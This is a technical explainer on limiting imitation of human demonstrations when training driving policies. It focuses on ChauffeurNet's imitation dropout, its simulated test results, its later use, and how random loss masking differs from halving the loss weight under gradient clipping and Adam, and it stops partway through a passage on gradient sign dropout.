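# Limiting the Imitation of Demonstrations When Training Driving and Control Policies

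## What a policy copies from demonstrations, and the ways to make it copy less

Imitation learning methods train software to drive a vehicle or move a robot. Engineers record an expert, usually a human, doing the task and fit a model to reproduce the expert's choices. In driving, this is still the dominant source of training signal, according to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Engineers do not have to define good driving, but the model reproduces whatever the recordings contain, including faults and habits, and sometimes matches the expert's choices for the wrong reasons. Several training methods therefore weaken the imitation, switch it off part of the time or drop it, so that the model learns more from the consequences of driving.

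### Basic terms and a running example

Pure imitation can fail when a car on a narrow two-way street approaches a vehicle parked on the right. A competent driver slows a little, moves left to pass, and returns to the lane centre. In *Learning to Drive*, a blog post about its research, the driverless-car company Waymo reports that an agent trained only to copy expert drivers got stuck behind the parked vehicle.

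The *policy* is the learned function that maps what the car observes to what it does next. It is often written π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s, where the state includes the road, the parked vehicle and the car's own speed. Some policies output steering and acceleration, while others output a planned trajectory, a series of future positions that a separate controller converts into steering and braking.

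A *demonstration* is a recording of an expert, used as training data. Driving logs often contain positions without the matching control commands. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) therefore solves for the steering and acceleration that would move a simple vehicle model from each recorded position to the next.

*Behavioural cloning* is supervised training on recorded pairs of states and actions. It adjusts the policy to maximise the average log π(a | s) over those pairs or, for a policy that outputs trajectories, to minimise the distance to the recorded trajectory. If the recorded driver steered two degrees left at 20 metres from a parked vehicle, training makes that action more probable in that state. The training objective does not depend on whether the car then clears the vehicle.

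*Reinforcement learning* uses that missing information. A *reward* R(s, a) scores the outcomes of the policy's actions. Lu and colleagues used a collision reward that is zero when the car is at least one metre from the nearest vehicle and falls by one point per metre as the gap shrinks below that, so a gap of 0.4 metres scores −0.6. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, and training maximises the expected sum of rewards over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. The immediate reward can be misleading, since driving straight on at speed incurs no penalty until the car is within a metre of the parked vehicle. Many algorithms therefore also train a *critic*, an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward after taking action a in state s. A good critic assigns a low value to driving straight on well before the crash.

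Cloning and actor-critic training use similar gradient updates. In the actor-critic update that Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) derive in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, each action the policy took contributes the gradient of log π(a | s), multiplied by Q(s, a). Cloning sums the same gradient over the demonstrator's actions but uses a multiplier of one for each, so a careless pass at 0.4 metres counts as much as a careful one at 1.2 metres.

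*Open-loop evaluation* compares the policy's outputs with recordings without letting those outputs move the car. *Closed-loop evaluation* lets the policy drive, so each action changes the next state. The results often disagree. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) reports that, among several imitation-trained planners, the ones with the best open-loop accuracy were often not the best in closed loop. Guan and colleagues give structural reasons: open-loop tests score the policy only in states the expert reached, and they penalize safe alternatives to the recorded path. Closed-loop tests also have a weakness when the other vehicles only replay their recorded motion, since a replayed vehicle can run into the tested car from behind. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) therefore count at-fault collisions separately in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*.

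### Covariate shift

A cloned policy never matches the demonstrator exactly. Suppose it steers slightly late, and the car ends up 30 centimetres further right than any recorded car at that point. The policy then has to extrapolate, so its next output is probably worse, and the car moves even further from anything in the data. This mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the policy reaches on its own is called *covariate shift*.

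*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a study in an open driving simulator, cites a result by Ross and Bagnell that a cloned policy's accumulated error can grow with the square of the length of the drive. For example, if a policy has a one-in-a-thousand chance per step of making an error from which it never recovers, it spends an average of about 5 steps off course in a 100-step drive. Doubling the drive to 200 steps raises that average nearly fourfold, to about 19.

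*SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for autonomous driving, cites earlier work to point out that demonstrations without mistakes also contain no corrections. More recordings of good driving are therefore of limited help, because they don't show a policy how to recover from an error. One established remedy, DAgger, runs the policy and asks the expert what to do in the states it reaches. Another, DART, injects noise into the expert's driving so that the recordings include recoveries.

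Both remedies give the policy more examples to imitate. Covariate shift is in this sense a shortage of examples, and weakening the imitation objective does not reduce it unless another training signal covers the unfamiliar states.

### Three kinds of undesirable copying

Recordings of human driving include the drivers' faults. Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, measured these faults in four datasets that researchers use to train driving models. The share of road users moving faster than 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h, ranged from 1.3% in nuPlan's training data to 6.3% in Argoverse 2's. In three of the four datasets, at least a quarter of the sideways distances to cyclists were below 1.5 metres, the German minimum for overtaking in towns.

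These figures are rough because the speed threshold is the same on every road and sensor noise produced some impossible speeds, close to 100 metres per second in the Lyft dataset. The counts also cover all road users, while cloning normally copies only the car that made the recording. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) is an exception because it adds the trajectories of nearby vehicles to the demonstrations.

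Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, examined only the human driver who was recorded, using NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned trajectories against driving rules on real recorded scenes. The driver scored zero on at least one rule in 12,576 of 103,288 training scenes, or 12%. Lane keeping accounted for 9,982 of these scenes and traffic lights for 2,156. Many of these zero scores may not reflect driving faults, because the lane-keeping rule fails a car that stays more than half a metre from the centreline for 20 consecutive steps outside intersections, and a careful driver could easily do that while passing a parked vehicle.

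By design, NAVSIM does not penalize a violation that the human driver also committed in the same scene. Guo and colleagues found that a published generator of training labels applies the same exemption to all 16,384 candidate trajectories in the scene. In 11,237 scenes, this removed a difference between candidates that the training loss would otherwise have used. A demonstrator's fault can therefore also enter through the rule-based part of the training signal, and reducing imitation would not remove a fault that enters this way.

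People also disagree about how much rule-breaking a policy should copy. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) reports that recorded drivers often broke both speed limits and the safety-distance rule, and deviated more from the safety-distance rule. It concludes that automated vehicles need knowledge of how people actually drive as well as of the written rules.

A policy can also copy a faultless driver for the wrong reason. In this problem, usually called causal confusion, the policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action in the recordings but does not cause it. For example, a policy using the copycat shortcut predicts the next action by continuing the previous one. Such a policy would brake for a parked vehicle only if the car were already braking. Open-loop tests are poor at catching this problem because, as Guan and colleagues warn, they may reward shortcuts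 based on the car's own motion.

A related problem arises when the demonstrator acted on information that the policy lacks. For example, a driver in a tall van sees over a parked vehicle that the oncoming lane is empty and pulls out. A policy with a lower camera can copy the maneuver but can't see over the vehicle to check the lane. Researchers call this the imitation gap, and *IGDrivSim* (2024) is a benchmark built around it.

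Engineers also put some bad driving into the data themselves. To counter covariate shift, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, shifted the car by up to half a metre midway through a recorded trajectory, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path through the new position to the original end point. The policy learns from these altered examples how to get back on course. In some of them, the car also hits another vehicle or leaves the road. The team kept those examples because penalties for collisions have no effect unless collisions occur in training. But an imitation loss treats every trajectory in the data as a target, so the team gave the altered examples a tenth of the weight of real ones to avoid teaching the policy to swerve.

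*SAFER* avoids the conflict by using different drivers to supply the states and the targets. Policies from half-finished training runs, chosen because they drive poorly, drive the car into dangerous situations. A competent expert then labels each state with the action it would take and an estimate of the state's value.

Engineers can discount the trajectories they deliberately added by hand, because they know exactly which ones they are. Finding a human driver's faults requires some judgement of outcomes, by a rule, a reward or a critic. A policy can learn a shortcut even from recordings in which every action is right, so a filter on the demonstrations would have nothing to remove.

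### The combined objective

Most methods that limit imitation start from a weighted sum of two losses. Bansal and colleagues' version is, in short form:

L = w_imit · L_imit + w_env · L_env

The *imitation loss* L_imit grows with the distance between the policy's output and the demonstration, here in position, heading and speed. The *environment loss* L_env penalises bad outcomes, such as the car's predicted outline overlapping another vehicle or the ground beside the road. Training computes these differentiable penalties from the predicted trajectory and the recorded scene, without running the policy in a simulator. The number w_imit is the *imitation weight*.

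A toy version shows what the weights do. Let the recorded driver pass the parked vehicle with a gap of 0.4 metres, and let g be the gap the policy chooses. Take (g − 0.4)² as the imitation loss and, for gaps under one metre, (1 − g)² as the environment loss. The sum is smallest at

g = (0.4 · w_imit + w_env) / (w_imit + w_env)

With equal weights, the car passes at a distance of 0.7 metres. Halving the imitation weight increases the distance to 0.8 metres, and the car leaves the full metre only when the imitation weight is zero.

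Real environment losses can be less helpful than the toy one. The collision term in ChauffeurNet measures overlap, so passing an object at 0.4 metres without contact adds almost nothing to the loss, and lowering w_imit would do little to make the car leave more room. The model's environment group also includes a term that penalizes departures from the shape of the recorded path, whatever the car's speed, so some imitation remains even at w_imit = 0.

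With reinforcement learning the same idea becomes a sum to maximise, which Lu and colleagues write as reward plus λ times the log-likelihood of the demonstrations:

E_π[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ] + λ · E_D[ log π(a | s) ]

Here λ is the imitation weight. The first average is over the states the policy reaches and the second is over the recorded data D, so the reward mostly determines what the policy learns in states far from any demonstration. The reward need not be differentiable and can simply indicate whether a collision occurred. However, training requires experience of what the actions lead to, which in driving usually means using a simulator.

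The weights on cloning and reinforcement learning are hard to compare between papers because the balance between the two also depends on the scale of the reward. *IGDrivSim* sets 1 for cloning and 0.05 for reinforcement learning, which suggests almost pure imitation only if the reward's scale is ignored.

### The reference-policy penalty

Imitation can also enter indirectly. Engineers first clone a policy π₀ from the demonstrations and freeze it. They then train a second policy by reinforcement learning and subtract a penalty for moving away from the frozen one. In the general form given by Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, the reward at each step becomes

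R(s, a) − α · KL( π(· | s) ‖ π₀(· | s) )

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The number α acts as the imitation weight, and a larger value keeps the policy closer to its starting point. In a transfer from Boston to Singapore, *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that a heavier penalty made the driving more realistic but lowered the success rate.

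The penalty depends on the order of the two distributions. With the learned policy first, as above, the penalty is heavy when that policy takes actions the frozen one almost never takes. Cornelisse and colleagues put the frozen policy first, which penalises the learned policy for rarely taking actions that the frozen one takes often.

Even if the second stage uses no demonstrations, the new policy can inherit their faults through π₀, along with any shortcut that cloning added. The penalty also applies in every state the new policy visits, including states that no demonstration covers, where π₀ is only extrapolating. Rudner and colleagues showed that this can be harmful. For Gaussian policies, the penalty includes the squared difference between the two policies' mean actions, divided by twice the variance of π₀. In a simulated robot-hand task, the variance of a cloned neural network collapsed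 in states away from the demonstrations, so the penalty pulled the new policy most strongly towards π₀ where π₀ had the least data behind it.

### The levers

Engineers can reduce direct imitation in five main ways, each of which amounts to a different rule for the imitation weight.

| Lever | Imitation weight | Effect in the parked-vehicle example |
|---|---|---|
| Mask at random | 0 or 1, drawn for each training example | On some examples only the environment loss shapes the pass |
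| Lower the weight | A smaller constant | The recorded gap still attracts the policy, less strongly |
| Fade it | High at first, falling during training | The policy copies the manoeuvre, then the reward reshapes it |
| Apply it selectively | Depends on the quality of the example | The 1.2-metre pass remains a target and the 0.4-metre pass does not |
| Remove it | 0 throughout | The recordings supply at most the street and the traffic |

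Of these methods, only selective imitation depends on telling good demonstrations from bad. Lowering the weight on imitation makes the policy copy a driver's smooth braking less, just as it does his speeding, so the other term in the objective has to encourage smooth braking instead.

Another intervention hides part of the policy's input without changing the imitation weight. Past motion dropout, for example, removes the car's own past positions from a random share of the training examples. In those examples, the policy must still match the recorded driver, using inputs such as the road, the signs and the parked vehicle. This can stop the policy from simply extrapolating its past motion, but it cannot stop it from learning to speed or to pass the parked vehicle at 0.4 metres, because the training targets still include both.

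## Imitation dropout: switching the imitation loss off at random

Researchers at Waymo introduced random masking of the imitation loss in 2018 as part of the driving policy ChauffeurNet. Bansal and colleagues published the work at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in 2019 and called the technique *imitation dropout*. They wanted to know how well a policy could drive after learning only from recorded data, without reinforcement learning. Plain cloning was not enough, so they added synthetic driving errors, then penalties for bad outcomes, then imitation dropout, and tested the policy after each addition.

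### What the policy receives and outputs

ChauffeurNet takes in a stack of images showing the scene from above, rather than camera images. A separate perception system detects the road users, and software draws the scene. Each image covers 80 by 80 metres at 20 centimetres per pixel, with the car always at the same point and 64 metres visible ahead of it. Some images show the lanes and stop signs, the speed limits, the intended route and the car's own outline. Others show the traffic lights and the other road users over the past second. One more shows the car's own positions over up to the past eight seconds. For every model in the study, the team hid these past positions in half of the training examples, a technique called past motion dropout.

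One network turns the images into features. A second network uses these features to predict ten future points, one after another and 0.2 seconds apart, so each plan covers two seconds. For each point, it outputs a position, a heading, a speed and a predicted outline of the car, in the form of a map of how likely the car is to cover each pixel. A controller then converts the points into steering and braking.

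Drawn scenes make it easy to invent new situations. The engineers can put the car half a metre out of place just by redrawing the picture. Bansal and colleagues point out that this would have been difficult with raw sensor data, because they would have had to generate a view of the street from a position where no sensor had been.

The training set contained about 26 million examples, equivalent to 60 days of continuous driving by expert drivers. The team left out long periods when the car was standing still, as well as highway driving, which requires seeing further than 64 metres.

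### The ten losses

The five imitation losses compare the predicted position, its sub-pixel correction, the outline, the heading and the speed with those of the recorded driver.

The environment group also has five losses, but only two penalise bad outcomes. The collision loss multiplies the predicted outline, pixel by pixel, by a mask of the other road users and adds up the result. The on-road loss does the same with a mask of everything that is not road. Two more losses train the network to predict where other road users will go and which pixels are road, without scoring the car's plan. The team added them because it expected the tasks to improve the features that all the outputs share.

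The remaining term, the geometry loss, keeps some imitation in place even when the imitation weight is zero. Training fits a smooth curve to the target positions, widens it to the width of the car, and penalises any part of the car's predicted outline that falls outside this strip. The strip contains no timing, so the car can move along it at any speed, or stand still, without penalty. Masking the imitation loss therefore leaves the policy free to choose its speed and timing, while the geometry loss still constrains its path.

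Suppose the target path itself clips a parked van by 0.4 metres, or two pixels. With the imitation losses off, each row of pixels alongside the van still adds two pixels of collision loss. Shifting the car's outline 0.4 metres to the left removes this loss, but it also puts two pixels in each of those rows outside the strip, which raises the geometry loss by the same amount. Any part of the car that is not alongside the van leaves the strip too, so the total can increase. A car that stops short of the van incurs neither loss. Because the published formula adds these losses without separate weights, it favours braking over steering round the van in this example. The policy has to learn to steer round from other examples, such as recordings in which the human driver passed a parked vehicle.

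No loss in the environment group rewards progress. A car that stayed still in a clear spot on its path would satisfy the collision, on-road and geometry losses, so the policy can learn to keep moving only from examples in which the imitation loss is switched on.

The penalties also affect the car's plan only indirectly. They are computed from the predicted outline, whereas the controller follows the predicted points, which are a separate output of the same network. An empty outline would reduce all three penalties to zero, and only the imitation losses discourage the network from producing one.

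### Why training needs synthetic mistakes

Early in training, a poor prediction may overlap another vehicle, and the collision loss corrects it. But the recordings contain no collisions, so the loss is almost zero once the predictions are close to the recorded positions. From then on, the policy learns nothing from it about what to do when the car is off course and heading for a parked van.

The altered trajectories, which push the car off its recorded course and back, supply those situations. The team discarded any that curved too sharply to be realistic but kept those that hit other vehicles or left the road. These keep the collision and on-road losses useful throughout training.

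But on the same examples, the imitation losses push the policy towards the collision. Altered examples get one-tenth the weight, and the description suggests that this weight multiplies the whole example. If so, it reduces the collision loss and the imitation losses by the same factor, so the conflict between them remains. To change their balance, the team had to lower the imitation weight relative to the environment weight.

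Bansal and colleagues explain the last two models in their series by saying that they do not want to imitate bad behaviour, but they created much of that behaviour themselves. The recordings contain no collisions, and the two penalties for bad outcomes do little about human faults such as speeding or passing too close.

### The masking rule

For each training example, ChauffeurNet randomly sets the imitation weight w_imit to 0 or 1 with equal probability and keeps the environment weight at 1, so the policy learns from the environment losses alone on about half of the examples. The choice doesn't depend on the quality of the demonstration, so the imitation loss is as likely to be dropped for careful human driving as for a synthetic crash.

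The obvious alternative to switching the imitation loss off at random is to give it a constant weight of 0.5. This keeps the average weight the same, as well as the average gradient for any given state of the network, so it is surprising that the two versions drove so differently.

### Five models and three tests

Bansal and colleagues trained five models, M0 to M4, and had each one drive in simulation. All five did well in simple situations, with 20 scenarios each for stopping at stop signs and red lights and for following lanes. The models differed in three harder tests, also with 20 scenarios each. The table converts the reported percentages into numbers of scenarios.

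| Model | What it adds | w_imit | w_env | Parked car: passes / collides / gets stuck | Off course: recovers | Slow car: slows down / collides / gets stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Cloning with past motion dropout | 1 | 0 | 4 / 10 / 6 | 0 | 15 / 0 / 5 |
| M1 | Altered trajectories | 1 | 0 | 11 / 9 / 0 | 10 | 19 / 1 / 0 |
| M2 | Environment losses | 1 | 1 | 8 / 12 / 0 | 10 | 19 / 1 / 0 |
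| M3 | Half the imitation weight | 0.5 | 1 | 11 / 9 / 0 | 20 | 20 / 0 / 0 |
| M4 | Imitation dropout instead of halving | 0 or 1 | 1 | 18 / 2 / 0 | 20 | 17 / 1 / 2 |

For the parked-car test, the team placed a vehicle on the right side of an undivided two-way street at four locations and started the car at five speeds, giving 20 scenarios. The altered trajectories alone stopped the policy from getting stuck, but it still hit the parked car in 9 scenarios. Adding the environment losses at full imitation weight raised the number of collisions to 12, and halving the imitation weight only brought it back to 9. With imitation dropout, the policy passed the parked car in 18 scenarios and then returned to the lane centre.

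The two remaining collisions may have been unavoidable. In some scenarios the car approached so fast that it had little time to move over, and the team had no perfect driver to show which scenarios were solvable. The team therefore considers the 10% collision rate useful only for comparing the models.

The recovery test started the car off-centre and at an angle to the lane, on the approach to a curve. M0 never recovered. M1 and M2 recovered in the half of the scenarios with lower starting speeds. M3 and M4 recovered in all of them, so imitation dropout had no advantage here over halving the imitation weight. The team believes that M3 and M4 did better because they put more relative weight on the added losses. The results fit that explanation, since M2 had the same losses at full imitation weight and did no better than M1.

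With a slow car ahead on a straight road, halving the imitation loss (M3) worked better than dropping it at random (M4). M3 slowed down in all 20 scenarios, and M4 in only 17. In the two scenarios with the highest relative speeds, M4 tried to pass the slow car and grazed the left edge of the road. Bansal and colleagues also report that the final model can be too aggressive in rare situations, such as when passing a slow vehicle.

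The policy had to go round the parked car in the first test, but slow down and follow the slow car in the last. Recordings of drivers slowing and following show the correct behaviour for the last test, but masking removes their speed and timing from training half the time. The geometry loss still discourages overtaking in these cases because it penalises leaving the recorded path, but it does not teach the policy when to slow down. The collision loss favours braking only when the predicted outline overlaps the car ahead. M4 succeeded in 55 of the 60 scenarios and M3 in 51, with the overall gain coming entirely from the parked-car test.

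### Other tests of the final model

To check whether M4 responded to the right causes, the team ran 20 scenarios with and without the stop signs drawn in, and another 20 with and without other vehicles. M4 behaved correctly in all of them. One published animation shows the car stopping at a stop sign, and the next shows it driving on with the sign erased. Waymo also shows the car stopping when a light turns from yellow to red instead of following the vehicles in front.

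These tests are good evidence against a copycat shortcut in M4, because M4 could not have inferred from recent motion that a stop sign had been removed. However, the team reports them only for M4. All five models had past motion dropout, which is meant to prevent this shortcut, and M0 also stopped at stop signs in the simple tests, so the removal tests do not show that imitation dropout made any difference.

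According to Waymo, M4 then replaced the company's own planner in a real Chrysler Pacifica minivan on a private test track, where it followed a curved lane and handled stop signs and turns. There are videos of these runs but no failure counts, and none of the other models drove the car. Waymo did not propose using the policy on public roads. It wrote that a fully learned system would have to meet an "incredibly high" bar to replace its planner, and the researchers concluded that ChauffeurNet was not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning.

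On 10,000 recorded test examples, M4's predictions were further from the human driver's path than M0's. In closed loop, M0 passed the parked car in 4 scenarios and M4 in 18. Choosing between the models by open-loop error would therefore have favored M0, although M4 drove better. Bansal and colleagues take this as a warning against open-loop evaluation. One would also expect a policy to have a larger open-loop error when half its imitation targets are removed.

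### How strong the evidence is

The evidence for random masking over halving comes from the parked-car test, where M4 passed in 18 scenarios and M3 in 11. Two equally good policies would differ by that much about 3% of the time if the scenarios were independent. They are not, because they come from only four locations. A policy that happens to suit one street can gain up to five passes at once, which is most of M4's seven-pass lead.

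Training also introduces chance, because two networks trained in the same way from different random starting points can drive differently, particularly in closed loop, where a small difference in steering affects what follows. Bansal and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain with a second pair of networks.

The team also tried only one dropout probability and one reduced weight. A constant weight of 0.2 might have done as well as masking, or made the policy worse at following slow cars. The team tested imitation dropout only in combination with the altered trajectories and the environment losses. The project's web page has videos of M0, M1, M2 and M4 but none of M3, so viewers cannot compare masking with halving.

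No test used demonstrations with known faults, which is the most important gap in the evidence on copying human faults. The team did not measure how often its expert drivers broke the speed limit or passed too close, or whether M4 did so less often than M0. The results support only the narrower conclusion that, with these losses and synthetic crashes, a policy trained with random masking hit fewer parked cars. Bansal and colleagues were also tentative about the technique, writing that they "experimented with" it and mentioning the search for alternatives among the things left to improve.

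### Later use

Few later planners appear to have adopted imitation dropout. Waymo's next paper on ChauffeurNet, *Attentional Bottleneck* (Kim and Bansal, 2020), does not name it. Kim and Bansal redesigned the network so that engineers could see which parts of the scene influenced its plan. They trained it with ChauffeurNet's default losses and training strategy, which may have included imitation dropout. Even if they used it, their tests could not have shown its closed-loop benefit, because they were open-loop and only compared plans with recorded trajectories and the recorded positions of other road users.

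The clearest adopters were Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) at the Chinese technology company Baidu. In *Exploring Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving with Feedback Synthesizer and Differentiable Rasterization*, they trained a planner on 400 hours of human driving from the San Francisco Bay Area. Like Bansal and colleagues, they used top-down drawings and randomly altered trajectories, and they dropped the imitation loss on some training examples "to further benefit from the task losses". They do not say how likely an example was to have its imitation loss dropped.

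Their design avoids two of ChauffeurNet's complications. Its four penalties cover overlapping obstacles, leaving the planned route, leaving the road and running red lights. None is based on the recorded driver's path, so masking the imitation loss removes the pull towards that path altogether. They also draw the car's outline directly from the predicted points with a differentiable formula, so the obstacle penalty adjusts the points themselves.

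The drawn outline is slightly blurred and fades out beyond the edges of the car, so the penalty starts before contact. When Zhou and colleagues cut the blur off at the car's edges, the planner passed 34 of 70 test scenarios (49%) instead of 39 (56%). Starting the penalty before contact can teach a policy to leave more room than the demonstrator did. ChauffeurNet's collision loss does this much less because it depends on overlap with the predicted outline.

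With imitation alone, the Baidu planner passed 11 of the 70 scenarios. Adding the penalties and randomly altered trajectories raised this to 38, and a design change that helps the network focus on relevant parts of the scene raised it to 39. The team then let the trained policy drive for a few steps, fitted smooth paths back from the places it reached, and added these paths to the training data, which raised the total to 49.

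None of these comparisons isolates imitation dropout. The large jump from 11 to 38 came when the team added the penalties and the altered trajectories together. They presumably added the masking then too, since masking has no purpose in the imitation-only version, which has no penalties. ChauffeurNet's results give reason to be cautious about crediting the penalties. Altered trajectories accounted for most of the early gain there, and the environment losses did not improve results on the parked-car test until ChauffeurNet's team reduced imitation.

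Speeding had become a major problem for the planner that passed 49 scenarios, and no penalty covered it. The human drivers may have been speeding, or the masking may have left the car's speed without guidance on part of the data. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but in both cases the planner lacked a signal against speeding, and Zhou and colleagues suggest adding a loss for it. Another common failure was not arriving, because the car got stuck or drove too slowly. For that they suggest a loss that encourages steady progress, similar to a reward in reinforcement learning.

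The ride also became less like human driving. The team scored comfort by how common the car's turning rates and jerks were in the human recordings. The score fell from 0.105 with imitation alone to 0.023 with the penalties and altered trajectories added, and to 0.015 for the version that passed 49 scenarios. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the altered data. Masking may have contributed, since it removes the only loss that encourages smooth, human-like motion.

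A conventional optimiser then corrected much of this. It takes the learned trajectory as a goal and enforces limits on safety and smoothness, which raised the number of passes to 66 and the comfort score to 0.133. Without a learned planner, the same optimiser aimed for the lane centre and passed 62 scenarios. Most of the complete system's protection against bad behaviour therefore came from explicit constraints at driving time, and the learned policy added four passes.

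Other parts of ChauffeurNet proved more popular. *Imitation with Spatial-Temporal Heatmap* (2023), which describes the second-place entry in a competition on the nuPlan driving benchmark, credits ChauffeurNet for its altered trajectories. *Pluto* (2024) combines altered trajectories with a form of dropout that hides inputs, and *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2023) randomly hides the car's own speed and acceleration from the network. None of these changes to the data or inputs required masking the imitation loss.

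Later comparisons with "ChauffeurNet" may not involve imitation dropout. *Interpretable and Flexible Target-Conditioned Neural Planners For Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses a version from L5Kit, an open-source toolkit, and lists its training loss as the squared distance to the target. That description includes no other loss to train on when the imitation loss is switched off, so the baseline's scores are not evidence about imitation dropout.

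More recent planners tend to keep the imitation loss and add a more detailed signal about outcomes. *AXE* (2026), a report on an entry in a closed-loop driving challenge, describes a planner that compares many candidate trajectories. Its imitation loss has a constant weight of 1. Separate losses, with weights between 1 and 3, train it to predict how each candidate would score on collisions, staying in the drivable area and progress. The team drops these score losses in scenes where every candidate has the same scores, because the planner cannot learn from them which candidate is better. The imitation loss remains in those scenes, whereas imitation dropout removes the imitation loss, and does so at random rather than based on the information in the example.

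*ReCogDrive* (2025) goes further and uses outcome scores as a reward. Its imitation-trained planner stayed close to the expert's trajectories but often collided or left the drivable area. *ReCogDrive* therefore samples several trajectories in each scene, scores them with NAVSIM's rules, and makes the better ones more likely. The policy can learn from its own bad trajectories without being trained to imitate them, which avoids the conflict that ChauffeurNet's synthetic crashes created.

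The move from drawn scenes to raw sensor data may also have made ChauffeurNet's method less attractive. *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, a survey by NVIDIA, describes a broader shift towards training policies on the consequences of their own actions. It notes that this has become much harder for policies that work directly from sensors, because the simulator has to render what the sensors would record. Training such a policy on examples where its car is half a metre out of place requires the same kind of rendering, whereas ChauffeurNet's engineers could redraw a picture.

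## Why random masking can differ from halving the weight

ChauffeurNet's masked model (M4) and halved model (M3) drove differently even though the average strength of imitation was the same in both, so something other than the average must explain the difference.

### Equal averages, different spread

For one training example, let a be the gradient of the imitation loss and e the gradient of the environment loss. Masking multiplies a by a random number m, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average gradient is then

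E[m·a + e] = ½·a + e

Randomly masking the imitation loss half the time gives exactly the same average loss as a fixed weight of one half. Ordinary dropout, which switches off units inside a network, changes the average loss because its masks pass through nonlinear layers, and this in effect adds a penalty. Imitation dropout adds no such penalty because it multiplies a loss that has already been computed.

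The two methods differ in how far single updates stray from the average. The variance of m is ¼, so masking adds |a|²/4 to the variance of each example's gradient. Training normally averages the gradients of a batch of B examples before each update. If every example has its own mask, the extra variance of that average is

(mean of |a|²) / (4B)

The typical size of the extra noise from masking is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. Even with a fixed weight, the gradient is noisy because the examples are chosen at random. When the imitation gradients across the data point in many directions and nearly cancel, masking roughly doubles the variance of the imitation part compared with the fixed weight, much as halving the batch would.

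With plain gradient descent, the noise from random masking largely averages out over many small steps. In the earlier toy example, the recorded gap to the parked vehicle was 0.4 metres and the environment loss favoured 1 metre. A masked policy would hover between 0.7 and 1 metre and average 0.8 metres, the same as with a halved weight. For the two methods to differ lastingly, something in training has to respond to the noise.

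### Clipping

Many training programs clip the gradient, shrinking any update above a set size. For example, a parameter might have an imitation gradient of +3, an environment gradient of −1 and a maximum update size of 1. Halving the imitation weight gives 1.5 − 1 = +0.5 at every step, which is below the limit. Masking the imitation loss one example at a time, with probability one half, gives +2 when the loss is on and −1 when it is off. Clipping reduces the +2 to +1 and leaves the −1 unchanged, so the average update is zero.

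A fixed imitation weight of one third would also give zero. Clipping therefore makes masking act like a weaker imitation weight here, because it shrinks only the steps that include imitation.

Larger batches remove the effect if clipping comes after averaging. The average clipped update is 0.25 for batches of two, 0.375 for batches of four and about 0.45 for batches of eight. In a batch of 100, the averaged gradient is typically within 0.15 of +0.5 and almost never reaches the limit, so masking and halving coincide again.

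Whether masking differs from halving also depends on which loss has the larger gradient. With an imitation gradient of +1 and an environment gradient of −3, halving the imitation weight gives a total of −2.5, while masking gives −2 when the imitation term is kept and −3 when it is dropped. Clipping turns all three totals into −1, so the two methods give the same result in this case.

### Optimisers that rescale the gradient

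Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the root mean square of its recent values. In the same example without clipping, halving produces a steady gradient of 0.5, so Adam divides 0.5 by 0.5 and takes a full-sized step. With masking and a batch of one example, the gradient is either +2 or −1. It still averages 0.5, but its root mean square is about 1.58, so the step is about a third as large. Because Adam averages before it divides, the parameter still moves in the right direction on average, but more slowly. With a batch of 100, the step is 96% of full size.

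Adam scales each parameter separately, so masking can add a lot of noise to some parameters' updates even when the batch is large. If three examples in a batch of 256 contain a parked vehicle, the parameters that matter mainly for parked vehicles receive about as much masking noise as they would in a batch of only those three examples.

Adam's running average also makes masked and unmasked steps less distinct. *Improved optimization strategies for deep Multi-Task Networks* (2021) points out that most optimisers carry earlier updates into the current one. Even if the imitation loss were masked for a whole batch, the update would still include some of the imitation gradient from previous batches.

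A fixed weight can also have less effect under Adam than its size suggests. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) shows that a constant loss weight cancels out for parameters that only one loss trains, though not for shared parameters. In ChauffeurNet, only imitation losses train the small sub-network for speed, heading and fine position. Under Adam, halving the imitation weight would leave that sub-network's updates practically unchanged, while masking would make them noisier and smaller.

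### Whether the noise itself helps

Noise may also improve training directly. Researchers have studied this in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks by combining their losses.

In *Reasonable Effectiveness of Random Weighting*, Lin, Ye and colleagues (2021) drew new random weights for the losses at every step, with the same average weight for each task. On NYUv2, a set of indoor images with three tasks, the random weights scored 1.04% better than equal fixed weights. The team also tried weights based on coin flips, a method close to imitation dropout, and repeated each variant eight times. All the variants beat equal weights, though the coin flips were less stable than smoother random weights.

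Lin and colleagues argue that the noise moves the network out of sharp minima, where a small change in the parameters raises the loss steeply, and into flatter ones that work better on new data. Their theorem supports only part of this. Under assumptions about the shape of the losses, it shows that training probably ends near a local minimum, and the bound on the distance gets looser as the noise grows. The link between flat minima and better performance comes from earlier research.

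The experiments also don't fully match ChauffeurNet. Lin and colleagues drew one set of weights for the whole batch, so a larger batch does not average out the noise. They trained on NYUv2 with Adam and eight images per batch, which makes it hard to separate a benefit of the noise from an effect of Adam's rescaling.

Chen, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Just Pick a Sign*, a paper by researchers at Waymo and Google, made the masking depend on conflict. Their method, Gradient Sign Dropout or GradDrop, compares the gradients g that the different losses produce at the same point in the network. It calculates

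P = ½ · (1 + Σg / Σ|g|)

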